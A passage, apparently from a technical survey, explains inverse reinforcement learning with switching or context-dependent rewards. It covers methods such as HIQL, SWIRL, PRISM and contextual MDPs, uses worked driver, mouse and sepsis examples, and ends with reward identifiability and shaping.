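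Each step of the calculation combines K modes with K modes, so 500 steps and three modes need about 4,500 small operations.

The maximization step first updates the chain. The new Π(i) is the average probability of mode i at the first step, and the new Λ(i,j) is the expected number of moves from i to j divided by the expected number of steps spent in i. Zhu and colleagues start the diagonal of Λ near 0.95 so that modes tend to persist at first, but fitting to the data can then move Λ to any values. HIQL therefore constrains Λ less than a sticky prior, which favours persistence throughout fitting.

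### Solving for the rewards

HIQL then finds each mode's reward function without searching through candidates. Under the Boltzmann policy with β = 1, the difference between two Q-values is the difference between the logarithms of the two action probabilities. Subtracting the discounted future from a Q-value leaves the immediate reward. Define

μ(s,a) = log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s,a,s′) max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. For any two actions a and b in the same state,

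r(s,a) − r(s,b) = μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)

If the hurried driver overtakes 88 per cent of the time, the log-odds of overtaking are about 2. When overtaking and staying behind lead to equally good futures, the immediate reward for overtaking must be 2 units higher. If the future after overtaking is worth 0.5 more because of the road ahead, the immediate reward is only 1.5 units higher.

HIQL compares each action with the average of the others and solves the resulting linear equations by least squares, one state at a time. The equations determine only the differences between rewards for actions in the same state, so adding the same amount to all of them gives another solution. The solution is also exact only for the current estimates of future value. Because these estimates depend on the rewards, the algorithm has to repeat the calculation for every state until they settle.

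HIQL estimates the action probabilities π(a | s) for each mode by counting how often each action occurs in each state. It counts over a random subset of the recorded steps, including each step with a probability equal to its posterior for that mode. This is fast and allows any pattern of rewards across the states, but each reward depends on a few local counts, and log π(a | s) becomes extreme when an action hardly ever occurs. If the transition rule is unknown, a second version of HIQL learns the future values from the recorded transitions.

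In the chain, a mode's chance of ending does not depend on how long it has lasted. A mode that continues with a probability of 0.95 at each step lasts 20 steps on average, but it is no more likely to end at step 50 than at step 2. For hunger, thirst and tiredness, the chance of ending usually changes with time.

### Switching that depends on place and history

In a plain Markov chain, the probability of switching between reward functions does not depend on the state, so a mouse is as likely to lose interest in water when it is far from the water as when it has just drunk. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015) removed this assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* by letting the switching probabilities depend on the state. In their example, a driver taking the highway to lunch changes route after finding that an electronic toll has come into effect.

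Letting the switching probabilities depend on the state adds many parameters. Three modes in a plain chain have six free switching probabilities, since each mode's three probabilities must add up to 1. With a separate table for each of 127 states, there are 762. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the number when they can observe features that influence switching, such as the toll. The probability of moving to a mode then depends on a weighted sum of those features, with the same weights in every state. This also lets the model predict switches in states that the demonstrator never visited.

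SWIRL, the model in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), combines switching of this kind with a reward that depends on the last L states:

P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ) and r(sₜ₋ₗ₊₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) for each mode z, with l = L

The first expression replaces Λ in the forward-backward passes, which otherwise work as before. The second lets the value of a place depend on how the animal got there. In one maze experiment, the water port supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. With L = 2, a reward function can assign a high reward to arriving at the port and a low reward to staying there, which a function of the current position alone cannot do.

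The choice of L therefore affects what counts as a change of reward. When a mouse reaches the port and then leaves, a model with L = 1 may need to switch from a water mode to another mode. With L = 2, one reward function could explain both the arrival and the departure. Two researchers could fit the same behaviour with different numbers of modes because they used reward functions with different amounts of memory.

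SWIRL handles history by treating each sequence of L states as one larger state. Sheng and colleagues object that the number of larger states grows as S^L. With 127 positions, there are 16,129 pairs and about 260 million sequences of four. Far fewer sequences are possible in a maze, because a mouse cannot jump between distant positions. If each of the four possible moves leads to one definite position, at most 127 × 4³ = 8,128 sequences of four positions can occur. The number still grows exponentially with L, so long histories remain impractical. Fitting SWIRL with L = 2 took 15 to 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and a run with L = 4 took two to three hours on a different graphics processor.

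The reward step takes part of this time. SWIRL computes each mode's values by repeating the Q-value update, then adjusts the rewards by backpropagating the likelihood gradient through 100 of these updates. It has no closed-form solution like HIQL's.

### A recurrent network in place of the chain

A Markov chain over two modes cannot represent how often something has happened, because neither the current state nor the current mode records it. Sheng and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated walker that becomes frustrated. Each barrier it meets adds one to a hidden counter c, and its probability of changing goal is 0.15c, up to a limit of 0.9, so the probability is 15 per cent after one barrier and 60 per cent after four.

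Their model, PRISM, replaces the chain with a recurrent neural network. The network reads the trajectory one step at a time and keeps a list of numbers that it updates at each step, so it can learn to store something like the count. At each step it outputs a weight h(t,k) for each of the K modes. PRISM combines these weights with the modes' Boltzmann policies:

P(mode k at t) = h(t,k) πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) / Σ h(t,j) πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

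The maximization step trains the network to reproduce these probabilities. It also fits each reward function with HIQL's closed-form method, weighting each step by its probability. The user no longer has to choose L.

PRISM does not need a backward pass, because it treats the modes at different steps as independent given the network's input. Sheng and colleagues say this reduces the number of operations from nK² to nK for a trajectory of n steps and K modes. With three modes, that is only a threefold reduction, and this part of the algorithm takes little time anyway. On the maze data, computing the probabilities took 0.03 of the 1.92 seconds per round, and most of the rest went to the rewards. A drawback is that the default network processes the steps only in forward order, so the driver's third choice cannot change the mode inferred for the second.

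The network also reintroduces the problem of rapid switching, because PRISM has no prior that favours persistent modes. For the maze data, Sheng and colleagues therefore added two penalties on changes in the network's output from one step to the next. A version with explicit transition probabilities predicted about equally well but gave reward maps that were harder to interpret, so how the maps look depends partly on how the model smooths the modes.

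In the experiments with discrete states, the network's input includes the current action as well as the current state, so the formula above uses the action twice, once in h and once in the policy. Suppose the network assigned every decision to overtake to the hurried mode and every decision to stay behind to the relaxed one. Whatever the driver did, the model would give the observed choice a probability of 0.88, so the probabilities of the two possible choices would add up to 1.76. If a held-out log-likelihood uses the same input, it can improve because the network copies the action, even if the model predicts no better.

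PRISM's network has about 50,000 parameters, compared with eight for HIQL's three-mode chain. PRISM's reward step also needs a finite table of states and actions. To analyse videos of robot arms, Sheng and colleagues sorted the images into 2,048 clusters and the movements into 32, and treated each cluster as one state or action. They acknowledge that this loses the continuous detail that dexterous movement requires.

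### Drift or switching?

DIRL assumes that the demonstrator's reward changes gradually, while the switching models assume that it jumps between modes. If the driver's hurry fades gradually, the preference for overtaking passes through zero, and while the driver is indifferent to the lorries, two consecutive choices agree half the time. If the driver switches between the two modes, there is no period of indifference, and two consecutive choices within the same mode agree 79 per cent of the time, even when we cannot tell which mode it is.

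This difference disappears when we average over many trips. If the driver switches abruptly but at a different moment each day, the share of trips in which the driver is still hurried falls smoothly. DIRL's shared weights describe that average, so a smooth curve from DIRL is not evidence that the reward changed smoothly on any one trip.

A steady drift in a strong preference can look like a switch, so an abrupt change in behaviour does not prove that the reward changed abruptly either. Suppose the Q-value gap in favour of overtaking falls by one unit per lorry, from +10 to −10. The probability of overtaking is still 95 per cent at +3 but only 5 per cent at −3, so nearly all the visible change happens within six lorries.

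Zhu and colleagues tested the two assumptions on a simulated walker. Whenever it hit a barrier, it had a 30 per cent chance of switching between heading for a goal and returning to the start, and at the eighth step it had a 50 per cent chance of giving up. HIQL predicted held-out trajectories better than DIRL. Raising DIRL's σ as high as 10, which allows much larger jumps in the weights, brought little improvement. Zhu and colleagues conclude that DIRL has difficulty representing sudden changes.

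But the walker hit barriers at different times in different trajectories, and even with a larger σ, the weights jump at the same step in all of them. The result may show a problem with sharing weights across trajectories more than with changing them smoothly. HIQL was also ahead when both methods used a single constant reward, so part of its lead came from how it fits rewards. Zhu and colleagues also ran HIQL from ten random starting points and kept the run with the best score on the test data, which favours HIQL. They selected runs in the same way for the mouse data from which they infer that real animals switch in steps.

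Some of SWIRL's developers have since argued for smooth change. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, object that a single label at each moment creates artificial boundaries and cannot describe overlapping behaviour. A mouse grooming its side, for example, may combine a grooming movement with a turning movement. Their model represents behaviour as a weighted combination of learned components, called motifs, and can convert the weights into a reward function that varies over time. However, they assume that a mouse in a maze switches between separate strategies, and they keep the smooth version for its body movements. This division seems sensible because an animal can go to only one place at a time but can do several things at once with its limbs. The better assumption may therefore depend on whether the states and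 actions describe where the animal goes or how its body moves.

### Planning as if the mode would last

HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM share an assumption that is easy to overlook. They let the mode change at any step, but they compute each mode's values as if it would last for ever:

Qᵢ(s,a) = rᵢ(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) Vᵢ(s′)

The value of the next state, Vᵢ, is for the same mode i as the current reward, and the calculation does not include the probability of switching modes. DIRL does much the same, using the reward of the current time step. These models therefore assume that the demonstrator does not expect its goals to change, even though they change repeatedly.

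This can distort the inferred rewards. Suppose a mouse's thirst has a 5 per cent chance of ending at each step, and the water is 20 steps away. The mouse has a 36 per cent chance of still being thirsty when it arrives. If it takes this into account and gets nothing from water once its thirst has gone, the trip is worth about a third of the value the model assigns it. The mouse's preference for the route would be weaker than the model predicts, so the model would infer a smaller reward for water, although the reward for drinking while thirsty is unchanged.

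Nguyen and colleagues leave switching out of the plan because the features that trigger a switch are often unknown until the demonstrator reaches the place where they matter, and they may vary over time. A driver who learns of the toll only at the highway could not have planned for it. The argument is weaker for a mouse whose thirst ends when it drinks, because its own action causes the change. If a demonstrator anticipates such changes, the value of being in one mode has to include the values of the modes that may follow.

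## How can a reward depend on a context the learner observes?

A switching model has to infer from the driving whether the driver is in a hurry. If the data include the driver's calendar, the learner can instead estimate a rule that maps calendar entries to reward functions. It can then apply the rule to days without driving data.

### From context features to reward weights

Belogolovsky and colleagues formalize this as a contextual Markov decision process, which consists of a set of contexts and a mapping from each context to an ordinary decision process. These processes share their states, actions and discount factor but can differ in their rewards and transition rules. The context stays fixed for a whole trajectory. The reward they analyse is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the context features and in the state features:

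R(s | c) = cᵀ W φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists k features of the state, c lists d features of the context, and W is a matrix with d rows and k columns. Multiplying c by W gives the reward weights for that context. In their proofs, the entries of c are shares that add up to 1. Suppose a driver under full time pressure gives speed a weight of 3 and safety a weight of 1, and a driver under no pressure does the reverse. A driver who is three-quarters of the way to full pressure has c = (0.75, 0.25). The weight on speed is then 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5, and the weight on safety is 1.5.

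The matrix W contains dk numbers, while K separate reward functions over the same features contain Kk. For example, ten yes-or-no context features make 1,024 contexts. With three state features, separate rewards for those contexts would need 3,072 numbers, and the matrix needs 30. If each context had its own context feature, the two counts would be equal and the rows of W would be the separate rewards.

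The saving depends on the effects of context features adding up. If being late raises the weight on speed by 2 and rain lowers it by 1, being late in the rain must raise it by 1. A driver who ignores the rain only when late doesn't fit this pattern unless the researcher adds "late and raining" as an eleventh feature.

### Learning the matrix

Belogolovsky and colleagues assume that the demonstrator acts optimally in every context, so they don't use a Boltzmann policy. For a candidate W, the learner finds the best policy in each context and computes how far that policy beats the demonstrator under the candidate reward:

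Loss(W) = average over contexts of cᵀ W (μ̂ − μ*)

The vector μ* holds the demonstrator's expected discounted feature totals, and μ̂ holds those of the best policy for W. The loss is never negative, and it is zero when the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal under the inferred reward in every context. Setting W to all zeros would also make the loss zero, but the main version of the algorithm prevents this by rescaling W to a fixed length after every step.

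Each step corrects W according to the context and the gap between the learner's and the demonstrator's feature totals. Suppose that in context (0.75, 0.25) the best policy for the current W collects 10 units of speed and the demonstrator collects 8. The learner lowers the speed weight in the first row in proportion to 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and in the second row in proportion to 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The loss is convex in W, so it has none of the bad local optima that EM can get stuck in. The learner needs only one trajectory per context because sampling errors average out over many contexts.

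After T steps, the bound on the remaining loss is proportional to √(dk) / ((1 − γ)√T). Each step can use a new context from the same distribution, so the bound applies to the average over that distribution, including contexts the learner hasn't seen. But the loss measures how well the demonstrator does under the inferred reward, so a small loss does not guarantee that the learner would do well under the true reward.

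Belogolovsky and colleagues also bound how much value a learner loses by reusing old plans in a new context. In each state, the learner evaluates its stored policies under the new context's reward and takes the action with the highest value. If the transition rule is the same in every context, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

2φₘₐₓ / (1 − γ) × distance to the nearest stored context

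where the distance is the largest difference in any one context feature and φₘₐₓ limits the size of the rewards. With φₘₐₓ = 1 and γ = 0.9, a new context at a distance of 0.05 costs at most 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 10, so this is a useful limit. At a distance of 0.5 the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing. The bound also takes W as given, so it cannot show that W is right for the new context.

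### Treating sepsis

Belogolovsky and colleagues tested the approach on hospital records of 14,591 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The context had seven features: sex, age, weight, level of consciousness, other illnesses, ventilation at the start, and readmission. Every four hours, the clinician chose one of five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers grouped measurements of blood pressure and fluids into 5,000 states. Each state and each action had its own feature, so W had 7 × (5,000 + 5) = 35,035 entries.

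They compared this matrix with a neural network that maps the context to reward weights, and with behavioural cloning, which predicts the dose without inferring a reward. The table gives the share of clinicians' choices for held-out patients that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward from a neural network | 83.7% |
| Behavioural cloning | 73.1% |
| Reward from the matrix W | 45.2% |

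Belogolovsky and colleagues conclude that clinicians adapt treatment to the patient's context. They may be right, but their comparison with behavioural cloning doesn't test this, because behavioural cloning also received the context and they did not run their own model without it. They cite two earlier methods that scored about 80 per cent, but on a different, though similar, data set.

The results are also evidence against a compact description of how the reward depends on the context. The matrix version, which has the guarantees, did worst by far. The neural network's layer sizes imply about 350 million weights, for a training set of roughly 8,750 patients. If clinicians' values depend on these seven features, the dependence is either far from linear or hard to express with these states.

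### Inferring the context from a demonstration

Sometimes nobody has recorded the context, but the learner has a sample of behaviour from it. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) trains one neural network to infer a context variable m from a trajectory τ and another to compute a reward f(s,a,m). Training uses unlabelled demonstrations of many related tasks. Given a single demonstration of a new task, the first network infers m and the second computes the reward. The variable m can be continuous, unlike a hidden mode with K possible values, so it can represent a destination between the training destinations.

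The reward network could learn to ignore m and fit an average reward to all the tasks. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues add the mutual information between m and the trajectories the reward produces:

I(m; τ) = average of log p(m | τ) − log p(m)

With two equally likely contexts, the mutual information between context and trajectories is 0 if the trajectories reveal nothing about the context and log 2 (about 0.69) if they reveal it completely. It is too hard to compute exactly, so the method trains the first network to recover the context m from the trajectories and trains the reward network to make m easier to recover. Training the reward network this way could exaggerate small differences between contexts, but the method also has to match the demonstrations, which should limit the effect.

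In simulated tests, Yu and colleagues gave the learner one demonstration of a new task and then changed the environment. In one test, they moved a barrier in a maze so that the demonstrated route no longer led to the goal. In the other, they disabled two legs of a four-legged robot, the "ant". The table shows the average total true reward, where higher is better.

| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
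|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrated behaviour | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| New training on a reward without m | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New training on the reward with m | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

Before the change, copying worked about as well as the method with m in the maze (−6.7 against −7.4), but much worse with the ant (219 against 846). Retraining also gave the agent practice in the new environment, but practice alone was not enough, since the reward without m failed on both tasks. The ant still earned less than half the expert's total.

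*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to large populations, such as taxi drivers with different trip preferences. A driver's reward also depends on where the other drivers are. To keep the mathematics simple, the model gives each value of m its own population. A driver who prefers short trips therefore competes only with drivers who share that preference, whereas in a real city drivers with different preferences compete with each other.

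Other recent methods restrict the kinds of reward that can be inferred or add guidance for the agent trained on the reward. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) treats every reward as a goal to reach and infers the goal from one demonstration without further training. It shows that similar methods can infer the wrong reward unless they account for how easy each state is to reach. For example, a driver takes the ring road to get almost anywhere, so time on the ring road is weak evidence that it was the destination.

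*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses recordings of related tasks to train a network to judge whether an action fits the task shown in a demonstration. The method does not need access to the environments of those related tasks, as earlier meta-learning methods typically did. Its reward adds a bonus for moving closer to states the demonstrator visited. Robots trained with this reward succeeded 81.2 per cent of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best competing method for each task. However, the bonus is meant to help the robot recover from mistakes, and may not reflect anything the demonstrator cared about.

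A context variable inferred from behaviour is also weaker evidence about values than a recorded context. After ten minutes on the road, it can summarize what a driver seems to want, but it does not identify what in the situation made the driver want it. A recorded context, such as the driver's calendar, lets the learner make a prediction before the trip begins.

### When the context sets the priorities

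Context can also change which objective comes first. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) gives the example of a car that puts travel time first on a highway, pedestrian safety first in a busy urban area, and avoiding uneven surfaces first in a construction zone. In a lexicographic order, a lower objective matters only when options are equally good on every higher one, so on the busy street no saving in time can make up for a loss of pedestrian safety. Three objectives have only six possible orders, so this is a compact way to represent how values depend on context.

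The context depends on the state, so it can change during a trip. The learner is given the order and the reward functions for each context, and infers only which context applies in which state. It computes a policy for each context and checks which policies agree with the expert's action in a state. If several contexts remain equally probable, it chooses the one with the highest priority. With ten expert trajectories per problem, agents using the inferred contexts reached their goals in 97 per cent of trials with a simulated underwater robot, 96 per cent in a warehouse and 63 per cent with a taxi. Rustagi and colleagues attribute the failures to mistakes about the context and expect more data to reduce them.

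### One reward over a larger state

Adding the context to the state, as in the earlier example of being late for a meeting, turns any context-dependent reward into a single reward function:

r̃((s,c), a) = r(s, a | c)

The rewritten bilinear reward is an ordinary weighted sum. Its features are all the products of a context feature and a state feature, and its weights are the entries of W. The driver in the earlier example has fixed weights of 3, 1, 1 and 3 on four such products. If the context never changes during a trajectory, both versions give the same Q-values and the same behaviour. We therefore cannot determine from such data, however much we collect, whether a clinician has one reward function or a different one for every patient.

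The choice still affects computation. In tests on a 12-square grid, Belogolovsky and colleagues found that a standard IRL method on the enlarged state took longer to run as the number of contexts grew, while their own method did not.

*Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) uses the single-reward description. In its simulations, a consumer chooses among products whose features and prices keep changing, and one unknown list of weights explains every purchase. Each new context therefore provides more evidence about the same weights, whereas a separate reward for each context would add more weights to estimate. The paper's guarantees assume that the consumer never makes a mistake.

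The context may also affect the transition rule rather than the reward. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert who knows which of two doors hides treasure and which hides a tiger. The expert always wants the treasure, so the door it opens depends on where the treasure is. A learner that can't see this context could wrongly infer two reward functions, one for each door.

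### Buying food before being hungry

The two descriptions can predict different behaviour when the context changes and the agent has a chance to prepare. With one reward over the enlarged state, the value of an action includes the contexts that may follow:

Q((s,c), a) = r(s, a | c) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) P(c′ | c) V(s′,c′)

The sum runs over the possible next states and contexts. An agent that has separate rewards but ignores future switches plans as if c will last forever. HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM make this assumption about each mode.

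Suppose a shopper who isn't hungry passes a shop that will be closed tomorrow. Buying food gives a reward of −1, for the effort and money it takes, and not buying gives 0. Having food tomorrow is worth 5 if the shopper is hungry then and 0 otherwise. With a 90 per cent chance of hunger tomorrow and γ = 0.9, a shopper who plans across contexts values buying at −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 3.05 and, with β = 1, buys 95 per cent of the time. A second shopper shares the first shopper's rewards in both contexts but ignores the possible switch to being hungry, and so values buying at −1 and buys 27 per cent of the time.

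An agent that ignores context switches when it plans can get stuck in a loop. The method of Rustagi and colleagues first computes each context's policy as if that context held everywhere, then uses each policy in the states where its context applies. One policy may send the agent into a neighbouring region, where the other policy sends it straight back. In tests with an underwater robot, a warehouse and a taxi, agents using these merged policies reached their goals in 88, 83 and 95 per cent of trials respectively. The method removes the loops by keeping the actions for higher-priority contexts fixed and replanning the others around them, which raised all three figures to 100 per cent. These tests used the correct contexts rather than inferring them. When the method infers contexts from an expert, it still compares the expert's actions with the original, isolated policies, so it might assign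 the wrong context to an expert who plans ahead for a switch.

A shopper who buys food when not hungry may be planning ahead, but a model with separate rewards can fit the same purchases by giving the not-hungry shopper a liking for shopping. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by changing what the shopper expects. If a friend promises dinner and the chance of hunger falls to 10 per cent, the planner's value for buying drops to −0.55 and the probability of buying drops to 37 per cent. Someone who simply likes shopping would keep buying as before. Failing to prepare is also ambiguous, because the shopper may not foresee being hungry or may foresee it and not care.

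### What evidence could settle

Because the rewriting is always possible, fitting a context-dependent reward cannot by itself show that someone's values depend on context. Evidence can show how compactly the dependence can be described. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) proposes that context often changes how much a feature matters while the underlying preference stays the same. A person may always want a robot arm to stay safe, but distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. The method learns how context reshapes each feature, then fits one fixed weight per feature.

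The method learns from people's choices between pairs of situations, not from demonstrations. In tests with simulated people, it needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as methods that learn the two parts together, after the same amount of initial training. The simulated people's preferences had exactly the structure the method assumes, so the result shows how useful that structure is when it holds, but not how often it holds. Twelve real participants also taught the method how context should affect two features. For each feature, about half shared a broadly similar pattern, and the rest had their own variations.

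We can also test whether a rule extends to new contexts. The held-out sepsis patients came from the same records as the training patients, so a large network could do well by matching each new patient to similar old ones. A harder test would leave every patient over 80, or every rainy day when the driver was late, out of training and check whether the learned rule predicts the choices in those cases.

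Testing whether people plan across contexts requires records in which the context changes predictably and the demonstrator has time to prepare. The sepsis records cannot provide this because the model keeps each patient's context fixed throughout treatment, but the driver's calendar could. If the driver fills the tank on Sunday evenings before early Monday meetings but not before free Mondays, Sunday's choices depend on Monday's reward.

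## Could unlimited data settle which rewards and modes are present?

More records of the driver's Sunday evenings would make that test more precise, but some questions about rewards would stay open even with unlimited records. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, apart from differences that do not matter, such as which mode we call mode 1. A model with several reward functions can fail to be identifiable in two ways. The data may determine how the demonstrator behaves in each mode but not the reward function behind that behaviour, or they may not determine the modes at all. Both problems arise even when the demonstrator follows a Boltzmann policy exactly, with a known β of 1.

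### Different rewards, same behaviour

In the lorry example, the road might stay clear once the driver has overtaken. If we then lower the reward for overtaking by 9 and add 1 to the reward for every later step, the two changes cancel when γ = 0.9, because the added rewards are worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 at the moment of overtaking. A driver who hates overtaking and enjoys a clear road to these degrees therefore behaves exactly like a driver who has neither feeling.

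This is an example of reward shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and change the reward to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s,a,s′) Φ(s′)

In the example, Φ is 10 on the clear road and 0 behind the lorry. Kang proves line by line that the Boltzmann policy stays the same. Let V(s) be the smoothed maximum, log Σ exp Q(s,b), and suppose that shaping raises every Q-value in state s by Φ(s). V(s) then rises by Φ(s) too, so the new Q-values should satisfy

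Q̃(s,a) = r̃(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) [V(s′) + Φ(s′)]

When we substitute r̃, the two sums over Φ(s′) cancel and leave Q(s,a) + Φ(s), as we supposed. Every action in a state gains the same amount, so the action probabilities do not change. The argument also works for methods that use the ordinary maximum, such as HIQL. HIQL's equations leave a constant free in each state, which is the same ambiguity.

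According to Kang, the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity of this kind in dynamic discrete choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the corresponding result for Boltzmann policies. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward function produces the policy π and makes v(s) the value of each state:

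r(s,a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s,a,s′) v(s′)

The behaviour does not determine v, so one number per state remains free. A maze with 127 positions and four actions has 508 rewards. The policy supplies 381 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each position add up to 1, so the other 127 remain free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards are also free wherever the demonstrator never goes.

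If the reward can also depend on the next state, more rewards are consistent with the same policy. Suppose that overtaking leads to a clear road nine times in ten and to another lorry otherwise. Adding 1 to the reward for reaching the clear road and subtracting 9 from the reward for reaching another lorry would not change the average reward for overtaking. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a Boltzmann policy determines such a reward up to shaping and this kind of redistribution.

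The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate show that all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank all policies in the same order. But on a busier road, where a clear road and another lorry are equally likely, the redistributed reward for overtaking is on average 4 units lower than the original. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the transition rule, however small, removes the guarantee, and reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can then be as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. A change in the discount factor has the same effect in any environment where the choice of action matters. Behaviour in one environment therefore does not ensure that learned rewards will carry over when the environment changes, which was Arora and Doshi's case for learning them.

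### A free term for every mode

HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM compute each mode's values separately, so we can shape each mode's reward function separately:

r̃ₖ(s,a) = rₖ(s,a) + Φₖ(s) − γ Σ T(s,a,s′) Φₖ(s′)

With three modes and 127 positions, Φ has 381 free values, one for each combination of mode and position. Letting the demonstrator anticipate switches would not reduce this number, because the mode would become part of the state and Φ could still take a different value for each combination.

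This means that a higher reward for a state in one mode doesn't show that the driver values that state more in that mode. Suppose a fitted model gives the clear road a reward of 1 in the hurried mode and 0 in the relaxed mode. Shaping the hurried mode with Φ = −10 on the clear road would lower that reward to 0 and raise the reward for overtaking by 9, and the model would fit exactly as well. We can still compare how strongly each mode favours one action over another in the same state. The hurried driver's log-odds of overtaking are about 2 and the relaxed driver's are about −2, whatever Φ is.

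Comparing the maps themselves requires a normalization, a rule that picks one version of each reward function. Economists usually choose an anchor action in every state and set its reward to a known value, such as 0. In a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor is replacement, and the modeller supplies its cost. Kang explains why this is enough. If a₀ is the anchor, its Q-value is the discounted value of the next state, and it also equals V(s) + log π(a₀ | s). Setting these equal gives

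V(s) = γ Σ T(s,a₀,s′) V(s′) − log π(a₀ | s)

This has only one solution for V, from which all the Q-values and rewards follow.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization and not a restriction because it rules out no behaviour, which is right for one reward function in one environment. But using the anchor to compare modes requires an assumption about the demonstrator. Scoring staying behind the lorry as 0 in both modes assumes that it is equally pleasant for the hurried and the relaxed driver. A hurried driver who hates sitting behind lorries would then appear to love overtaking.

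Researchers can also narrow the choice by letting the reward depend only on where the demonstrator is, not on its action. The data may then leave only a constant undetermined, provided that the actions in each state lead to sufficiently different places. Each mode still has its own constant, so a researcher could conclude that a thirsty mouse values the water port more than its home, but not that the water port is worth more to a thirsty mouse than to a tired one.

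### Observing the same reward in two environments

The driver who hates overtaking would overtake less often than the driver who doesn't mind it if their exit were just beyond the lorry. Overtaking would gain them only one step of clear road, too little to make up for how unpleasant the first driver finds it.

Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Suppose that we observe one reward function at work in two environments. Each environment gives an expression for r in terms of its own unknown values, and the two expressions must agree for every state and action:

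log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s,a,s′) v₁(s′) = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s,a,s′) v₂(s′)

With n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. If the environments are different enough, the equations determine the reward function up to a constant. The environments can even be physically the same, as long as their discount factors differ and the actions have varied enough effects.

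*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an easy test for "different enough". The matrix of coefficients in these equations must have rank 2n − 1, which leaves only one direction, the constant, undetermined. All 100 randomly generated pairs of environments, with 18 states and five actions, passed. On a grid of 100 squares, observing two demonstrators was enough if one's moves went astray 20 per cent of the time and the other's 40 per cent, or if the two had different discount factors.

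The method fails if the state includes something the demonstrator can't influence, such as rain. If a driver receives 5 extra units of reward at every step on rainy days, the Q-values of all actions rise equally, so the driver's choices stay the same. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can make the reward identifiable in this case. This matters for context-conditional methods because demonstrators can't influence most of the contexts these methods use. For example, records of how someone drives on meeting days and on free days can't show which days the driver prefers.

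Predicting behaviour in a new environment does not always require identifying the reward. If observing behaviour there would not narrow down the reward any further, every reward function that fits the old environments also gives the right policy in the new one. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a windy grid with 400 states. After four demonstrators had acted under different wind patterns, the reward was still not identifiable, but the recovered version gave the best policy under a new pattern. The same was true in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates, where demonstrations at volatility levels of 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict investment at 0.6. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, such as sales and capital, they recovered the weights exactly.

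All these results hold only if the reward function is the same in every environment, and multiple-intention methods drop that assumption. A driver who stops overtaking near the exit may have disliked overtaking all along, or may have switched to another mode on seeing the exit. A change of environment is therefore evidence about a mode's reward only if we have another reason to think the mode stayed the same. An experimenter could block a corridor partway through a session while keeping a mouse thirsty, but nobody can do this in an existing data set.

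### Telling two modes from one

So far we have assumed that each mode's policy is known. To see whether data can determine the modes, we consider a hypothetical population of demonstrators who face the same choice between left and right. Half of them go left with probability 0.9, and the other half go left with probability 0.1.

As with one lorry per day, one decision from each demonstrator is not enough, because half of the decisions are to the left both in this population and in an indifferent one. If we record two decisions from each demonstrator, both are to the left with probability 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41. For indifferent demonstrators the probability would be 0.25, so two decisions from each are enough to rule out a single mode.

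They are not enough to recover the two policies. The table compares the true population with three others by the probability that every recorded decision is to the left. The probabilities of all other patterns follow from these.

| Population | One decision | Two decisions | Three decisions | Four decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All go left with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Half with 0.9, half with 0.1 (true) | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.365 | 0.328 |
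| 60% with 0.827, 40% with 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.339 | 0.280 |
| 39.5% with 0.95, 39.5% with 0.05, 21% with 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.365 | 0.335 |

With two decisions, we cannot distinguish an even split between the two groups from a 60:40 split with quite different policies, because there are three unknowns (each group's probability of going left and one group's share) but only two independent frequencies.

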